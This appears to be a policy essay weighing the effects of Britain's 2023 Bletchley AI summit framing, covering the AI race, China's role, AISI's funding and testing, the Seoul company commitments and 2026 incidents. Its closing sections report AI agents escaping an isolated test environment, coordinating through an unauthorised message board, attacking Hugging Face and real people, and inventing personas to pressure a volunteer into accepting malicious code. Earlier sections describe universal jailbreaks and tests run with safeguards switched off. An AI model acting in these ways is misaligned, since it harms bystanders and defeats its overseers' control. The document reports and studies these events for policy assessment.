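DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. David Sacks said the model showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to remove rules that might hold American companies back. Three weeks later in Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion investment fund for Europe. RUSI noted that investors had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to American AI infrastructure in the preceding months. European leaders could see a Chinese competitor and an enormous American building programme, so they did not need a British warning to know that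 AI mattered. Bletchley contributed to these announcements mainly indirectly, by starting the series of summits at which the leaders made them.

American officials gave other reasons for competing. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the AI Action Plan promised the winner economic, military and geopolitical advantages. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes Trump's foreword to the plan, which called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. None of the officials quoted in Transformer's history of the race mentions Bletchley. One of them, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". If warnings about very powerful AI made governments race, sceptics like him should have been less keen to compete. Instead, they changed the aim of the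 race from reaching AGI first to getting the world to use American chips and software.

It is harder to dismiss the milder charge that Britain, by concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks, reinforced the habit of treating AI as a matter of security. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that people tell the story of a new cold war largely because officials and commentators treat AI this way. But a summit explicitly about national security would have reinforced the habit more, and the American controls were already its strongest expression. The framing probably accounts for well under a twentieth of the race.

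The framing even persuaded one government to spend less on competing, since Sunak moved the taskforce's money from building British capability to safety.

### China's seat at the table

Sunak's decision to invite China was contentious. In his Royal Society speech, he acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude it, but argued that no serious AI strategy could ignore one of the leading AI powers. China signed the declaration but did not attend the smaller meeting on safety testing.

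Ritchie and colleagues call the Bletchley Declaration the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Signing a declaration is easy, and the two countries continued to compete over chips and models. But a government that treated Bletchley purely as the start of a race would have had little reason to let its rival attend. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric for years, welcomed the consensus as "much-needed progress" in *The AI Summit was a promising start* (2023). After the Paris summit he still praised Britain and France for bringing the two powers together, and hoped that others would build on it. He works on AI risk and wanted the summits to succeed, but he is also among the people most likely to have noticed if Britain had started a race.

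Cooperation among the safety institutes was narrower. Their international network, which the United States chaired, left out Chinese institutions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think this weakened the prospects for working with China. Including China was difficult at first because it had no direct counterpart when the network first met in November 2024. That changed in February 2025, when Chinese researchers and policy specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the Paris summit, with government support. They proposed international cooperation to prevent serious AI risks, and RUSI recorded that Chinese experts made the same appeal in Paris. The network's members could have invited them without changing what they said about catastrophe.

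## What the framing produced, and what would have happened anyway

The same sort of test applies to the framing's gains as to its losses. A new institute or a company's promise counts as a gain only if it reduced severe risk and would have come later, or been weaker, without Britain's emphasis on catastrophe. The main possible gains are AISI, the International AI Safety Report and the Seoul commitments.

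American officials and companies had started some of this before the Bletchley summit. In July 2023 seven leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly for biological and cyber risks, and that outsiders would take part in the testing. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, dates the practice of publishing such policies to that month. Biden signed his AI executive order on 30 October, two days before the summit opened.

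Britain did not invent pre-release testing or company safety policies, but some of what would have happened anyway would not have lasted. Biden's order lasted until January 2025, whereas AISI has remained in place through the departures of two prime ministers and a change of governing party. It is therefore fair to compare what Britain produced with what remains of the American measures now, which is much less than was in place in autumn 2023.

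### AISI's money and access

The technology department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30, and expected this to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the decision in the context of that year's security incidents, so not much of the increase can be credited to the framing.

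CAISI, the American equivalent, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports an additional $10 million loan spread over two years, and still puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The United States has most of the leading companies and had Britain's institute to copy, yet it spent far less on the same job. This suggests that a British government without a strong interest in catastrophic risk might have spent even less.

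For the most thorough tests, companies gave AISI much more than early access to a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to unreleased versions of the company's safeguards, models without some of their usual guardrails, and the written reasoning of its internal misuse monitors. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking. Anthropic gave testers similar access, including the scores its filters assigned to each attempt.

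### What the tests found

The first three rows of the table come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The last comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Each figure is the share of tasks that the best models completed.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
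| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None (before April 2025) | 73% (April 2026) |

In biology, AISI compared two groups of people without scientific training, one using frontier models and the other using only the internet. The group with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. This was the sort of help to amateurs that Sunak warned about in 2023, although writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

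AISI also ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. But the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

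These results gave ministers a better basis for planning than Sunak's speech, provided they treated the trends as provisional. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February, and that the next models exceeded that trend too. Officials who had planned around the first figure would have had much less time than they expected.

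The findings on safeguards are more mixed. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, meaning a way round the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes in one system and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

DSIT's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is too generous, because AISI had compared two unnamed systems in one of the best-defended areas of misuse, and it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. Safeguards seemed to depend mostly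 on how much effort each company put into them.

### Did companies change anything?

The clearest case is OpenAI's work with AISI on biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. One group of flaws had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

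Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a larger change. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's filters, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The company credits the British and American institutes jointly, so AISI deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI's repair of two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, the best-known quick fix of that summer, followed work by CAISI alone.

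Both companies published these accounts on the same day and had an interest in appearing cooperative. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also reported that the tests led to concrete improvements, but it was praising its own staff's work. The accounts are still fairly credible because they describe specific failures in products the companies were selling. It is harder to know what would have happened without AISI. OpenAI had other outside testers and put more than 5,000 hours into testing its biological safeguards, so it would probably have found some of the same flaws, perhaps later.

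AISI remained useful in 2026, but it could not always check that flaws had been fixed. Transformer reports that the documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several flaws found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests in GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards. But the testers could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That autumn's dispute over access showed that AISI's testing depended on permission.

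Models outside the arrangement affect how much all this reduced severe risk. Anyone can download an open model and cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A stronger safeguard on GPT-5 may therefore not keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long, but it can give hospitals, laboratories and security agencies some months to prepare, which helps if they use the time.

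### The International AI Safety Report

An interim version of the scientific assessment promised at Bletchley came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

There is some evidence that governments used the report. Peter Kyle cited the first edition when he kept loss of control in the renamed AISI's remit. But the institute was already doing this work, so he may have used the report to justify a decision he would have made anyway. In Paris, the organisers confined the same edition to a side event. Despite the report's wide official backing, it is hard to point to a law or treaty that a government would not have adopted without it.

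The framing also mattered less to the report than to AISI. Bengio and his colleagues covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control. Governments at a summit on all AI harms could have commissioned nearly the same document, and France might have had less reason to sideline it. Without any summit, scientists would still have reviewed the evidence, but governments could more easily have ignored a review they had not asked for.

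### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks. As the law firm Freshfields summarised the terms, each company would also:

- state the point at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would stay below that point;
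- not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so;
- publish the details before the French summit.

METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies in late 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published no qualifying framework.

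So three-fifths of the signatories had kept the promise that was easiest to check, although METR does not vouch for the quality of the documents. The promise to withhold a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets and applies its own threshold. Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time, but said governments would need to back them with regulation.

The idea behind the frameworks came from Anthropic's 2023 policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published versions before the Seoul summit, so the commitments did not prompt those three documents. They are more likely to have prompted the other nine. Four of those appeared just before the Paris summit, which was the deadline, and the deadline probably influenced their timing. Some of the companies would probably have needed similar documents within a year or so to comply with the EU's AI Act. But without the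 Seoul commitments, fewer companies would have been following the practice that California made compulsory in 2025.

The Seoul commitments also reached beyond the American companies that had dealt with the White House in 2023. Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada published frameworks, but five of the six companies that published nothing were also from outside the United States, three of them from China. International agreement had led these companies to sign, but it gave no one the means to enforce the commitments.

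### Testing under another name

A summit on all AI harms might still have produced a testing body. The AI taskforce had its funding before Sunak took up extinction risk, and his plan for AISI included tests for bias. Testing a model for bias also requires some of the same skills as testing its knowledge of biological weapons, because both involve giving the model many carefully chosen tasks and working out what its answers mean.

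But the two kinds of test require different access. Anyone can use the public version of a model to study whether it discriminates between job applicants. To learn what a model could contribute to a biological weapon, testers need it before release and with its safeguards off, and some of them need security clearance. Companies would have had little reason to grant such access to an institute that worked mainly on fairness. A broader summit would probably have produced a smaller body, more interested in how employers and public services use AI and less able to find the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic repaired. The framing therefore deserves well over half the credit for AISI in its present form.

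A security label is a more serious alternative, because AISI has had one since February 2025. OpenAI began working with the institute on biological misuse three months later, so the name evidently didn't deter the company. Ministers could have recruited the same specialists in 2023 to study the same threats from weapons and cyberattacks, under a name that Bouverot and Lutnick would have found less objectionable.

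A security summit might have saved little, however, since it would have given France more to oppose and made it harder for China to attend. A Chinese company might then have been less willing to sign in Seoul, and fewer governments might have backed Bengio's report.

Security bodies may also keep their findings to themselves. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and the benchmark that Trump ordered that month is to be classified. AISI has so far continued to publish under its new name, and researchers elsewhere use its free testing software, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its then director, Beaumont (2025). If Britain had placed the work inside GCHQ in 2023, companies might have received the same advice about their safeguards, but the public and other governments would have learned less. The best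 alternative in 2023 was probably what Britain has now, an open research institute with "security" in its title. It would have kept most of the benefits of AISI and avoided some arguments about the word "safety".

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to an independent review summarised in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. One security specialist attributed the breach to researchers setting roughly 200 impossible tasks, which the agents tried to get round. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access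 to real systems.

AISI then disclosed an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a simulated hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. The models had internet access, and their developers' cyber filters were off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

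AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from an isolated environment. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered this access quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, and learned of the problem when its general security systems detected unusual traffic. In some runs, a badly written task had also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

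AISI, which Britain founded to reduce the danger from such systems, had therefore exposed strangers to it. This has to count against the institute's benefits, even though its staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. Seven months earlier the government had said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but by the summer this was no longer true.

AISI contributed to the response mainly by explaining its own failure. It warned GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and told OpenAI on 3 August what the company's model had done. It now requires staff to justify any internet access, and it has begun work on monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Other testers can copy these changes, and OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, rival companies and independent evaluators to agree safer methods. METR and Redwood Research,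 a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, carried out the independent review of the Hugging Face breach.

The British government also put AISI to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents caused by agents, Tech.eu reported in October. In the Budget later that month, it set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Britain had spent three years learning to test models before it funded a dedicated unit to deal with agents that had already escaped control.

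The incidents are relevant to whether the warnings of 2023 were sound. Sunak had called loss of control the most unlikely danger. Agents have now deceived people and attacked outside organisations without being told to, so the subject is hard to dismiss as science fiction. They did so in artificial conditions, while trying to complete tasks that people had given them, and AISI could not establish how far its agents understood that their targets were real. The incidents were far less serious than human extinction and much more like the unintended harm that the signatories described at Bletchley.

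The incidents offer no evidence on the separate question of whether the framing provoked opposition. Bouverot rejected the word "safety" two years before the Hugging Face breach, and Vance spoke in Paris 17 months before it. Both were reacting to warnings about events that had not yet happened.
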